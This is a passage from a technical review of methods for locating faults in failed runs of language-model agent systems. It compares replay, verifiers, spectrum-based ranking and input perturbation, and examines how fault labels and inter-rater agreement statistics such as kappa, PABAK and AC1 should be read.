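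Lucky successes are a problem for AgenTracer's labels too. Suppose the fault is at step 6, and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding even if the correction doesn't help. The search tries five earlier steps first, so the chance that one of them is wrongly blamed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The remedy is to rerun each step many times, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

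That remedy takes a lot of computation. Correcting each step of a 29-step run in turn, and rerunning the later steps once each time, takes up to 406 new steps, or 14 times the original run. Ten reruns per step would take up to 140 times the original, and the uncorrected controls would double that. In the search experiments, suffix regeneration used about 29,400 tokens for each correct diagnosis of a hop-2 fault, compared with 5,750 for frozen-hop repair and 3,960 for the judge. Most of this difference comes from suffix regeneration's low accuracy, since it used only about twice as many tokens per attempt as the judge.

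Reruns also require the system's environment to be in the same state as in the original run. This is easy to arrange for arithmetic problems but may be impossible for an agent that has sent emails or used a website that has since changed.

### Finding an error's source without a full rerun

In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang and colleagues separate an error's source from its symptom with a test that takes less computation than a full rerun. Their verifier, PRO, rewrites suspect steps without continuing the solution to a new answer. It first finds where the reasoning visibly breaks down, then shortlists up to five steps that could be the source. A language model rewrites each one and checks whether the new version follows from the earlier steps and supports the next one. The model then chooses a step from the shortlist based on these results, the order of the steps and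 the place where the error appeared.

One example concerns a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning contains an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 sound medically reasonable, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV, a verifier that checks the steps in order, flagged step 5. PRO flagged step 2, where the experimenters had planted the error.

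The rewriting test has a weakness, because it compares the rewritten step with the original next step. In the five-step pens solution, a good rewrite of step 3 would be "The 30 returned pens must come off the 96", but this contradicts the original step 4, "So there is nothing to subtract". The step that caused the error could therefore fail the test because its rewrite was correct. A full rerun would avoid this by generating a new step 4. PRO treats the rewriting result as only one piece of evidence, which should limit the harm.

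On 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench, PRO's accuracy in finding the first error was 0 to 5.8 points higher than GoV's, depending on which of four language models was used. The gains were larger on medical reasoning with planted errors, at 8.4 to 14.7 points, but PRO also raised more false alarms on correct solutions there. The clearest support for PRO comes from an arithmetic task whose length Wang and colleagues could vary. PRO scored slightly lower than GoV on the shortest version (98.4 against 99.4) but well above it on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). One would expect this pattern if PRO's advantage lies in tracing errors that have had room to spread.

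Removing the final stage cut PRO's accuracy on ProcessBench from 68.1% to 44.9%, so PRO depends heavily on that stage. But the stage includes making the shortlist, rewriting the steps and choosing among them, and the experiment didn't test these separately, so the rewriting may have contributed little.

### Ranking components over many runs

Spectrum-based fault localisation, an older technique from software testing, runs the system many times without correcting anything and ranks each component by how closely its activity correlates with failure. Rewards can be used to define failure, for example as any run that scores below a threshold.

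One common formula, named Ochiai, gives a component the score

suspiciousness = F / √(N × (F + P)),

where F is the number of failed runs in which the component was active, P is the number of successful runs in which it was active, and N is the total number of failed runs. Suppose the pens pipeline answers 20 questions and fails on 10. It skips the retriever when the question contains every fact, and the calculator when no arithmetic is necessary. The counts are invented.

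| Module | Active in failed runs | Active in successful runs | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Calculator | 9 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Parser | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Integrator | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |

The retriever ranks first, but it may not be faulty. The parser might do badly on questions that leave out a fact, which are also the questions that need the retriever. The parser and the integrator get the same score because both are active in every run, so the formula can't distinguish them.

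Pouget, Chockler and colleagues dealt with both problems by making random changes (*Ranking Policy Decisions*, 2020; NeurIPS 2021). They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning to play games and balance a pole on a cart. In each run, they selected situations at random and replaced the agent's action in those situations with a default, such as repeating the previous action. A run passed if its reward exceeded a threshold, set to give a good mix of passes and failures. They then used four formulas, including Ochiai, to rank the situations by how much the agent's own choice seemed to matter.

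Pouget and colleagues randomly chose which actions to replace, so a link between a replacement and failure is better evidence of cause than a link in ordinary runs. To check the ranking, they kept the agent's own choices only in the top-ranked situations and used the default everywhere else. The simplified agents often performed about as well as the originals while using the default in 90% of situations. The pole-balancing agent's choices mattered most when the pole was close to falling, although the pole was more often near the centre. A decision can be important and correct, so the ranking measures something closer to contribution than to fault.

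Researchers have since applied the technique to teams of language-model agents. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) presents Famas, which runs a failed task repeatedly and looks for patterns in the agents and actions that appear. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this approach alongside causal analysis and language-model judges, and notes that judges are expensive on long logs. Spectrum analysis needs many runs but can rank every component from the same set, whereas replay needs separate reruns for each component.

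Accuracy so far is modest. *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Famas found the responsible action 29.35% of the time. Nguyen's own bachelor's thesis tested a simpler version on HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, running each of five tasks 20 times. Nearly every agent role takes part in nearly every run, so Nguyen weighted the roles by how many messages they sent, or by how many of those messages resembled the final code. The best version ranked the right role first in three of the five tasks but never found the right top three, and adding runs didn't reliably improve the results.

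These results are only suggestive because they cover just five tasks, and one of the hits in the thesis is weaker than it looks. In a task that failed in 11 of 20 runs, an earlier version of the method ranked the right role first with an Ochiai score of 0.741. But any role active in every run would score 11 / √(11 × 20), or 0.742, and the next three roles scored between 0.722 and 0.740. The scores showed little more than that these roles were always active. Nguyen acknowledges that the reference labels are also uncertain, since they came from a language model rather than from people or planted faults.

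### Changing the input instead of a component

SETA, by Chowdhury and D'Souza, also reruns the system, but it changes the input. For the rail-inspection system, they added fog, snow, blur and other distortions to photographs of railway scenes. The system contains an object detector and five classifiers that read details such as the number on a speed sign. SETA runs the system on the original and distorted versions of a photograph and compares each module's two outputs. For example, the detector must not report new objects in the distorted version, and a classifier must give the same label for both.

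A module's failure contribution is

failures in which the module breaks its checks / all failures.

Dividing each module's contribution by the total for all modules should then give shares of blame that add up to 1, but the published scores don't add up to 1. For fog, they are 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the signal classifier, a total of 0.85. The total is 1.05 for brightness and about 0.10 for one type of noise. The scores therefore can't be shares of blame, though they may still show which module is most sensitive to each distortion.

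SETA also counts a failure whenever any module breaks a check, even if the system's final output is right. If fog makes the detector misplace a sign, the classifier may misread it, so both modules break their checks even though only the detector was at fault. Chowdhury and D'Souza accept that their scores show correlation, not cause, and suggest adding interventions in future work.

In a test on a group of three independent image classifiers, SETA estimated each classifier's accuracy to within 2 points of the true figure. This supports its way of measuring each module's reliability, but errors can't pass between these classifiers, so the test doesn't cover the hard part of fault localisation.

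SETA's main advantage is that it doesn't need corrected outputs or right answers. Its drawback is that it detects only inconsistency, so a parser that drops the returned pens however someone words the question would pass every check.

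## What counts as the correct answer when a fault is located

Researchers score a diagnosis by comparing it with a reference label, whether the diagnosis comes from rewards, replay or a language-model judge. But annotators don't all look for the same thing when they label a fault, so two careful annotators can choose different steps of the same failed run and both be right.

### Four definitions of the faulty step

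Suppose five agents work on the pens question, whose answer is 66. The calculator and the integrator see only what the other agents pass to them, while the other three can read the question.

| Step | Agent | Output | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | "12 × 8 is 86. Parser, list the quantities." | Wrong sum, which no other agent uses |
| 2 | Parser | 12 boxes, 8 pens each | Leaves out the 30 returned pens |
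| 3 | Calculator | 12 × 8 = 96 | Correct for the list it received |
| 4 | Verifier | "The list matches the question." | Misses the omission |
| 5 | Integrator | 96 pens remain | Reports the approved number |

ProcessBench defines the correct answer as the first incorrect step, so most of the accuracy figures for process reward models use this definition.

For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues labeled the fault as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the pens example, correcting the planner's sum doesn't change the result, but adding the returned pens to the parser's list leads to the correct answer, 66, so the label is step 2.

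*Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the correct answer as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. The run can still recover after step 2, because the verifier is supposed to compare the list with the question. The wrong answer becomes certain when the verifier approves the incomplete list at step 4, so the label is step 4. In a similar example from the paper, one agent invents a fact, a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, and the label goes to the verifier.

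A reward model that always found the first incorrect step would therefore put this fault in the wrong place under both of the other definitions. The mismatch also affects results already described. Monte Carlo labels depend on whether any continuation still succeeds, which is close to the third definition, but researchers test the resulting reward models on ProcessBench, which uses the first. Some of the apparent noise in Monte Carlo labels may come from this difference in definition.

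The fourth option is to accept several answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently examine 289 failure logs. Each expert marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. In the pens run, one expert might mark steps 2 and 4 and another only step 2. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

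Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that most failures have no single correct attribution. The figures don't quite establish this, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. An expert who marks every slip will disagree with one who marks only serious mistakes, even if they would choose the same step when asked for the decisive one. An example supports the conclusion better. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks that starting with code is acceptable. Reading the log more carefully won't settle this, because the analysts disagree about what a correct run would look like.

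To score a model against the ranking, the team uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from search engines that gives more weight to the top of a list:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), and nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal ranking).

Here gᵢ is the gain for the step in position i, which in the simpler version is proportional to the share of experts who marked that step. Suppose one step was marked by three experts, another by two and a third by one. A model that swaps the first two, and so names the wrong step first, still gets an nDCG of 0.92.

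On this version of the score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.58 on the longer logs and 0.80 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. According to In and colleagues, such results mean that language models were never as bad at this task as Who&When suggested, and that they looked worse because it assumed a single right answer. But the researchers changed the models, the labels and the score together. Isolating the effect of that assumption would require scoring the same diagnoses against one label and against the full ranking.

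### How Who&When was labelled

Zhang, Yin and colleagues labelled 184 failure logs in three rounds. The annotators first worked alone and flagged the logs they were unsure about. They then discussed those logs, disagreeing about some, and finally checked one another's labels. In the original experiments, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the labels.

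Some of the labels may be impossible to recover from the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that for at least 21% of the failures, a developer can't make a reliable attribution from these logs alone. In such cases, a method's answer may differ from the label only because both are guesses.

The same paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems that includes the missing inputs and a working copy of each system. Before discussing uncertain cases, its annotators agreed more on which agent was at fault than on which step (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps). A judge with access to the full record identified the right step in 30.3% of failures, compared with about 17% without the inputs and the description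 of the system. Accuracy on agents fell less, from 65.9% to about 54%. Letting the judge rerun the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. These accuracy figures are all for judges that had the correct answer to the task.

### Testing labels against the chance of success

An annotator who chooses a decisive step is making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such claims on a coding agent. They restarted failed runs from recorded intermediate states many times to estimate

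V(hₜ) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t.

The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The point of no return is the first step from which V stays below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each step. Measuring when failure becomes inevitable in this way takes 331 continuations per failed run.

Four language models, acting as judges, labelled the first mistake in 47 failed runs. They named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell where the largest loss occurred, and 43 came after the point of no return. At 107 of the labels (66%), the estimated chance of success didn't drop. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. A human annotator did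 somewhat better than the judges, but the chance of success still didn't drop at 5 of the 10 human labels tested.

The 66% figure is noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, a real drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would look like no drop about a third of the time. But only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested had a measured drop of 0.2 or more, so the judges rarely chose a step with a large drop.

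However, a label can be correct even if V doesn't drop at the labelled step, because V compares a run with the same agent's usual behaviour. If the parser left out the returned pens every time, the chance of success would already be low before step 2 and wouldn't fall there, even though the omission was the fault. Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes faults that ruin every attempt but not ones that the agent makes often.

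Which step has the largest loss also depends on the other agents. Suppose the pens run has a 70% chance of success at the start. If the verifier catches nine omissions in ten, the chance after step 2 is still 63%, and most of the loss comes at step 4. If it catches one in ten, the chance falls to 7% at step 2. The log is identical in both cases, so a judge can't tell from it which step is decisive without knowing how reliable the verifier usually is.

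*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids labels by crediting a diagnosis if acting on it makes the replayed run succeed. This criterion is closer to what an engineer needs, but the paper acknowledges that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. In the pens run, repairing either the parser or the verifier would earn credit.

### The best results of 2026

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) obtained 55.20% exact-step accuracy on the shorter Who&When logs, the highest in a comparison of published methods. They used Claude Opus 5, which didn't see the correct answers. The model turns a log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps by an agent, and an edge connects two nodes if something the later one reused from the earlier one contributed to the failure. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and moves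 backward along an edge only if it can confirm in the original log that the error spread along that edge.

This procedure is designed to trace a visible error to its source, and it helps most where errors have had time to spread. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on faults at step 5 or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%. But much of the overall gain came from simpler changes. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent was enough to raise Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.63% to 48.41%. The 20.63% baseline may be unusually low, since the AgenTracer team had measured 38.83% for the same model on these logs. Still, it seems that the layout of a log can matter as much as the choice of model.

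The previous best result in the comparison was 51.60%, from RAFFLES (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge proposes a fault and separate evaluators check it against different criteria. Influence graphs beat RAFFLES by four logs. On the 58 longer logs, influence graphs found the right step in 29.31% of cases and RAFFLES in 22.41%, but two other methods tied with influence graphs. Plain prompting may do as well. Zheng and colleagues report 52.38% for GPT-5.6 Terra on shorter logs and 39.29% for Claude Opus 4.8 on longer ones, but their test sets were smaller (apparently 63 and 28 logs), so the results don't establish a ranking.

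Bakish and colleagues also report that influence graphs came within three steps of the fault in 84.00% of the shorter logs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide baselines for judging this score by calculating how often the labelled step is among the first three or the last three in these logs.

| Required closeness | Influence graphs | Always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
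| Exact step | 55.20% | 15.87% (step 1) |
| Within one step | 64.00% | 51.59% (step 2) |
| Within three steps | 84.00% | At least 81.75% (step 4) |

The last figure follows because none of these logs has more than 10 steps. Step 4 is within three steps of everything except steps 8 to 10, and the labelled fault is among the last three steps in only 18.25% of logs. Someone who always answered "step 4" without reading the logs would do almost as well on this measure as the best method, so only the exact-step result demonstrates skill.

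### Planted faults and natural ones

Experimenters can avoid disputes about labels by planting the faults themselves. The pipeline in *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects an error. It produced 12,326 failures from 26 source benchmarks. Another dataset, Aegis, by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, has about 9,500 automatically labeled logs, but the labels identify only the faulty agent.

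A planted fault may not have caused the failure, just as most errors planted in the search agents did no harm. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* therefore keeps only injections that turn a success into a failure. This filter can still keep a harmless injection if the run would have failed anyway. Suppose half of all injections are harmless and half always cause failure, and the agent fails 20% of the time without any injection. The filter then keeps 10 harmless injections for every 50 that cause failure, so one label in six is wrong.

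Knowing the location of a fault also does not settle which definition to use. If an experimenter had planted the parser's omission in the pens run, the label would be step 2. An annotator who followed *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would still blame the verifier, and one who looked for the first incorrect step would blame the planner.

A bigger concern is that planted faults are easier to find. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute, a simple ranker that learns which word and character counts distinguish the labelled step from other steps in the same log, then picks the step with the highest score. They trained and tested it separately on planted and natural failures. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B, a general language model, without training it on these benchmarks.

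| Test set | Faults | Average length | Random guess | Qwen2.5-14B | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When Pro*, text logs | Planted | 6 | 31.11% | 62.34% | 88.50% |
| Who&When, shorter logs | Natural | 9 | 11.90% | 18.25% | 37.46% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 8.72% | 23.85% | 27.06% |

(The lengths are calculated from the numbers of logs and records. The accuracies in the first row average over agent systems. Counting every log equally, RecordRoute scores 90.86%.)

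RecordRoute also had far more planted failures to learn from, 6,257 compared with 218 in TraceElephant, and the TraceElephant logs are much longer. But neither difference explains Qwen2.5-14B's results on the two sets of short logs. The model wasn't trained on either set, yet it did far better on the planted faults. The agents, tasks and prompts also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a score on planted faults is a poor predictor of how often a method will find natural ones.

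Planted faults could be easier to locate because they are more blatant, or because the planting leaves traces. *Who&When Pro* provides evidence of traces. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task, RecordRoute still found the planted step in 86.75% of logs, so it can hardly have relied on understanding the mistakes. Position also helps, since choosing the last step is correct in 49.38% of logs. On agent systems that RecordRoute hadn't seen in training, its overall accuracy fell to 49.03%, no better than choosing the last step. On new tasks it was 81.99%, so what RecordRoute learned seems to be specific to the agent systems and how they write.

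*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that attribution methods may still have skill when position predicts the labels this well. A method may find the last step by reading the log properly, but its score can't show that it did. Benchmarks should therefore report what a guess based on position would score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained AgenTracer-8B partly on planted faults, which makes it the closest thing to a test of whether such training transfers to natural faults. Its step accuracy on the shorter Who&When logs rose to 37.30%, so some of what it learned did transfer. But RecordRoute, which only counts words and characters, reached 37.46% on the same logs after training on about 100 natural failures at a time. Thousands of artificial labels may therefore help no more than a hundred natural ones, although the two methods differ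 in too many ways to be sure. None of these studies compared a model trained only on planted faults with the same model trained on natural faults, which would answer the question directly.

### What models rely on when they name a step

If a model can find a labelled step without understanding the mistake, its accuracy won't carry over to systems that behave differently. Zheng and colleagues examined the internal activations of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for information about the faulty step. They fed each model a failure log and recorded its activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a step was the labelled one.

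The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. On the shorter logs, Qwen 7B with the best prompt named the right step 14.29% of the time, while the probe identified it 47.62% of the time. For Qwen 0.5B, the figures were 23.81% and 36.51%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and conclude that the models contain the information but don't express it.

That conclusion needs a control, because the probe learned from labelled logs and the prompted model didn't. A probe could learn that faults tend to come early, or that a certain agent is usually to blame, even if the model encodes nothing about the mistake. Zheng and colleagues don't report a probe trained on position alone. Duan and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. A classifier trained only on position scored 15.87% on the full set of shorter logs, so position alone can't explain the probes' success.

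Word counts might explain more of the probes' accuracy. RecordRoute, which uses no language model, scores 37.46% on these logs, about the same as the 36.51% from the probes on the two smallest Qwen and Llama models. The Qwen 7B probe scores about 10 points higher, but with what appears to be 63 test logs, the margin of error is about 12 points. It is also unclear how Zheng and colleagues chose which layer's probe to report. If they picked the best one on the test logs, the scores would be too high. The activations do contain information that helps predict the label, but this may be little more than the wording of the step.

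In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues tried to make the models use this information. They found some attention heads (parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on) that tended to focus on the labelled step, and others that influenced which step number the model wrote. They then used votes from the first group to choose a step and pushed the second group toward writing its number. This intervention, which they call grafting, raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the shorter logs from 14.29% to 30.16%, and gave every model higher step accuracy than the best prompt did. Agent accuracy usually rose too, but it fell in 3 of the 14 comparisons, most sharply for Qwen 7B on the longer logs (from 64.29% to 32.14%). The results show that the heads' votes are more accurate than the models' answers, but not what makes those heads focus on a step.

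Changing the log is a more direct test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used it on judges that had learned from a benchmark's labels. The judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but they had learned to look for where one agent, ALFAgent, stopped reasoning. When the auditors added more task-related reasoning after that point, the judges' scores fell by up to 99 points. The original error was still in the log, so a judge that had recognised it should have given the same answer.

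## What agreement between raters shows

Researchers often defend a set of fault labels by showing that two raters agreed, and they usually report this agreement as a kappa, such as the 0.91 for DeCoRL. Kappa measures reliability, or how consistently raters label the same failures. An engineer also needs the labels to be valid, meaning correct.

Agreement between raters shows that their diagnoses are consistent, but it does not show that they are correct. If two people check the pens pipeline by reading each run from start to finish, both will blame the integrator whenever the parser has dropped a number. Their kappa could be close to 1 even if most of their diagnoses are wrong.

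Disagreement is more informative. If each failure has one correct label and two raters choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong. So if they agree on a share A of the failures,

average accuracy of the two raters ≤ (1 + A) / 2.

If two raters agree on 71% of failures, their average accuracy is at most 85.5%. Their agreement doesn't set a minimum, since they could both be wrong every time they agree. Poor agreement is therefore good evidence against a set of labels, but good agreement only weakly supports them.

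### How kappa depends on the mix of failures

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters decide whether the parser caused each of 100 failures, and they agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 if each rater blames the parser 50 times, but only 0.44 if each blames it 90 times, because the raters would then agree more often by chance.

| | Mixed set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both blame the parser | 45 | 85 |
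| Only rater A blames it | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B blames it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither blames it | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the skewed set, the raters would agree 82% of the time by chance, so they have little room to do better. But the lower kappa also reflects a real weakness. When rater A clears the parser in the skewed set, rater B agrees only half the time, compared with 90% of the time in the mixed set.

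But kappa can also fall even when the raters are just as accurate. Suppose each rater independently judges 95% of failures correctly, whatever caused them. Kappa is 0.81 if the parser causes half the failures and 0.61 if it causes 90% of them. Raters will therefore tend to get a higher kappa on a balanced sample than on failures as they ordinarily occur.

### PABAK and AC1

Two other statistics keep the form of kappa but calculate chance agreement differently. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that raters who guess choose every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is then always 50%, so

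PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some cases and choose evenly between the categories when they do. It treats a lopsided set of labels as a sign that they rarely had to guess. With two categories,

chance agreement = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the share of all the raters' labels that fall in one of the categories. In the mixed set, PABAK and AC1 are both 0.80, the same as kappa. In the skewed set, PABAK is still 0.80 and AC1 rises to 0.88, while kappa falls to 0.44.

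These assumptions can make a useless diagnosis look good. Suppose a tool always identifies the parser as the faulty component, and this matches the reference labels in 90 of 100 failures. Kappa is 0, but PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. PABAK and AC1 are reasonable summaries of how often two raters agree, but they don't show whether a method can distinguish one fault from another.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report PABAK and AC1 because kappa can be very low when one label dominates. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent and agreed on 92% of them, giving a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. Both annotators called 183 pairs equivalent, and they agreed on only one of the other 17. With only two labels, as the PABAK figure implies, kappa would be about 0.1 at most. The results are good evidence that most of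 the pairs were equivalent, which is what Zhao and colleagues wanted to check, but not that the annotators could recognise the exceptions.

### A failure category that depends on the instructions

Raters can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about why. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, collected 2,316 usable records from 12 language models solving grade-school word problems in 11 languages. The problems were variations on only eight structures. The study's main category was Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In the pens example, the model might write that 30 pens came back but never subtract them. This category describes a kind of mistake rather than a faulty component, but applying it is still a claim about what went wrong.

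Claude Sonnet 5, as the inspector, read each question, reference answer and response, then quoted any evidence for each category. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. One main category was Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are good but a later error spreads.

Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. The five-step pens solution would fit both, because its first two steps are correct and its third mentions the returned pens but misuses them. Collapse was the most common category in all 12 models when the program checked for it first, but Drift was the most common in 11 of them when the program checked for Drift first. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% on the same evidence. A diagnosis that stops at the first module to fail a check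 also depends on the order of the checks, though there is at least a reason to check modules in the order they run.

Native speakers of the 11 languages, one per language, then judged a sample of 179 responses. They saw neither the inspector's verdict nor the name of the category. Later, a second speaker of each language judged the 142 responses that the first had marked wrong.

| Raters | Question | Responses | Raw agreement | Kappa |
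|---|---|---|---|---|
| First speakers and inspector | Is the answer right? | 178 | 97.8% | 0.932 |
| First speakers and inspector | Is this Collapse? | 142 | 50.7% | 0.093 |
| First and second speakers | Is this Collapse? | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| Second speakers and inspector, original instructions | Is this Collapse? | 106 | Not reported | 0.147 |
| Second speakers and inspector, human instructions | Is this Collapse? | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |

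The skewed labels don't explain the kappa of 0.093, because raw agreement was barely above the 45.7% expected by chance, and PABAK and AC1 were even lower than kappa, at 0.014 and 0.015. Adding a second group of speakers provided evidence that people could use the category, since the two groups agreed with each other at 0.659 (95% interval 0.514 to 0.785). This excludes 21 responses that the second group marked "Unclear". Counting them all as Collapse lowers the agreement to 0.467.

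Beesetty then gave the inspector the same instructions as the human raters, which raised its kappa with the second group from 0.147 to 0.636. The original instructions had used a wider definition, asked for evidence of every category, given no example and told the model to judge against the reference answer. All of these changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The kappa between the same model's labels under the two sets of instructions was only 0.197. A low kappa between a model and people may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model or the category.

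The rise to 0.636 still doesn't show that the labels are correct. The people and the model now had the same definition and example, which, as Beesetty acknowledges, may have led them all to the same narrow reading. There was no independent way to check which responses were cases of Collapse.

Even the kappa of 0.932 includes some agreement on a wrong verdict. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems left out a phrase saying that certain puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and the models generally answered 11%. The speakers and the inspector compared these answers with the reference and agreed that they were wrong, although the models had correctly solved the translated problems.

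Beesetty found this mistake because the raters disagreed. The inspector found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses to these problems that the first speakers had marked wrong, while the two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. Excluding the whole round of problems that contained the bad translations raises the kappa between the first speakers and the inspector only from 0.093 to 0.180, so the translations don't explain most of their disagreement.

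### When models agree with each other more than with people

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) studied why school students made mistakes in recorded mathematics tutoring. Raters gave each of 100 cases one of six labels. One label was a procedural slip, in which the student used the right method but carried it out incorrectly. Another was a conceptual gap, in which the student had the wrong mathematical idea. A third covered cases with too little information for a diagnosis.

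Agreement among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranged from 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with labels that two researchers had settled through discussion was only 0.524 to 0.597. The three models' majority vote agreed with the researchers' labels at 0.568, no better than the best single model.

All three models diagnosed conceptual gaps too readily by the researchers' standard. They classified only 9–10% of cases as having too little information, compared with 21% for the researchers. In one case, a student completed two correct steps before the recording became unclear. The researchers made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

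The researchers could also be wrong. Before they discussed the cases, the kappa between them was 0.588, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the researchers had first matched each other. The kappas come from only 100 cases, and the interval for the models' agreement with each other slightly overlaps the intervals for their agreement with people. But someone who saw only the kappas between the models would have no reason to suspect a shared error.

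### Labels that name the stage at fault

The other two studies are closer to fault localisation because their labels name the stage at which a system failed. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) examined models that answer questions from documents. Four labels covered failing to find the evidence, selecting the wrong or incomplete evidence, failing to combine it, and turning it into the wrong final answer. Two more covered unreadable output and ambiguous cases. Rules assigned the labels automatically by comparing the model's answer and cited passages with the correct ones.

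To check the rules, Xia and a second person independently labelled 300 failed answers. They agreed on 71.0%, with a kappa of 0.588, and then resolved their disagreements. The rules matched the final human labels in only 51.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.355.

The rules labeled 74 cases as failures to combine evidence, compared with only 16 in the final human labels. Even if the 74 include all 16, the rules' precision for this label is only 16/74, or 22%. Xia accepts that the rules can't establish the cause of individual failures and uses them only to describe broad patterns. But the rules' total for this label is more than four times the human count, so broad patterns that depend on it are also doubtful.

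*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests memory systems that give a coding agent a record of earlier work. In 231 cases, the agent succeeded less often with the record than without any memory. A script labelled each case with the first stage that broke:

- Coverage: the system never stored the relevant history.
- Ranking: it stored the history but retrieved an unrelated record.
- Form: it retrieved something relevant, but the record left out the useful fix or buried it in other text.
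- Use: the record was good, but the agent still failed.

Two language models then relabelled every case using the same written rules, without seeing the script's labels. Their kappas with the script were 0.32 and 0.24, and their kappa with each other was 0.35. No human checked the labels. The models matched the script exactly on coverage, but their prompts included whether the system had stored the history, so the match is no evidence that they could have worked that out themselves.

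The raters disagreed mostly about ranking and form. If we combine these two labels, all three raters place most failures there (62% to 81%), so they agree that the main problem is the record the agent receives. An engineer still has to know which stage to repair, because a ranking fault calls for better search and a form fault calls for a better way of writing records.

*VibeMemBench* also replaced the bad records with ones that had helped in earlier tests. Across the 160 cases that the script had labelled as form faults, 196 more runs succeeded. This is better evidence that the records were at fault than agreement between raters is. But it can't settle whether the fault was in ranking or form, because a good replacement would repair either.

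### Comparing the kappas

The kappas in these studies are not directly comparable because the raters were answering different questions.

| Study | What the raters labelled | Raters | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Whether a model noticed part of a problem and then dropped or misused it | Two groups of native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Cohn and colleagues | Why a student made a mistake, six labels | Two researchers | 100 | 0.588 |
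| Cohn and colleagues | Why a student made a mistake, six labels | Pairs of models | 100 | 0.755–0.781 |
| Xia | How a model failed to use evidence, six labels | Two people | 300 | 0.588 |
| Xia | How a model failed to use evidence, six labels | Rules and final human labels | 300 | 0.355 |
| *VibeMemBench* | Which stage of a memory system broke first, four labels | Script and each model | 231 | 0.32 and 0.24 |
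| *VibeMemBench* | Which stage of a memory system broke first, four labels | Two models | 231 | 0.35 |

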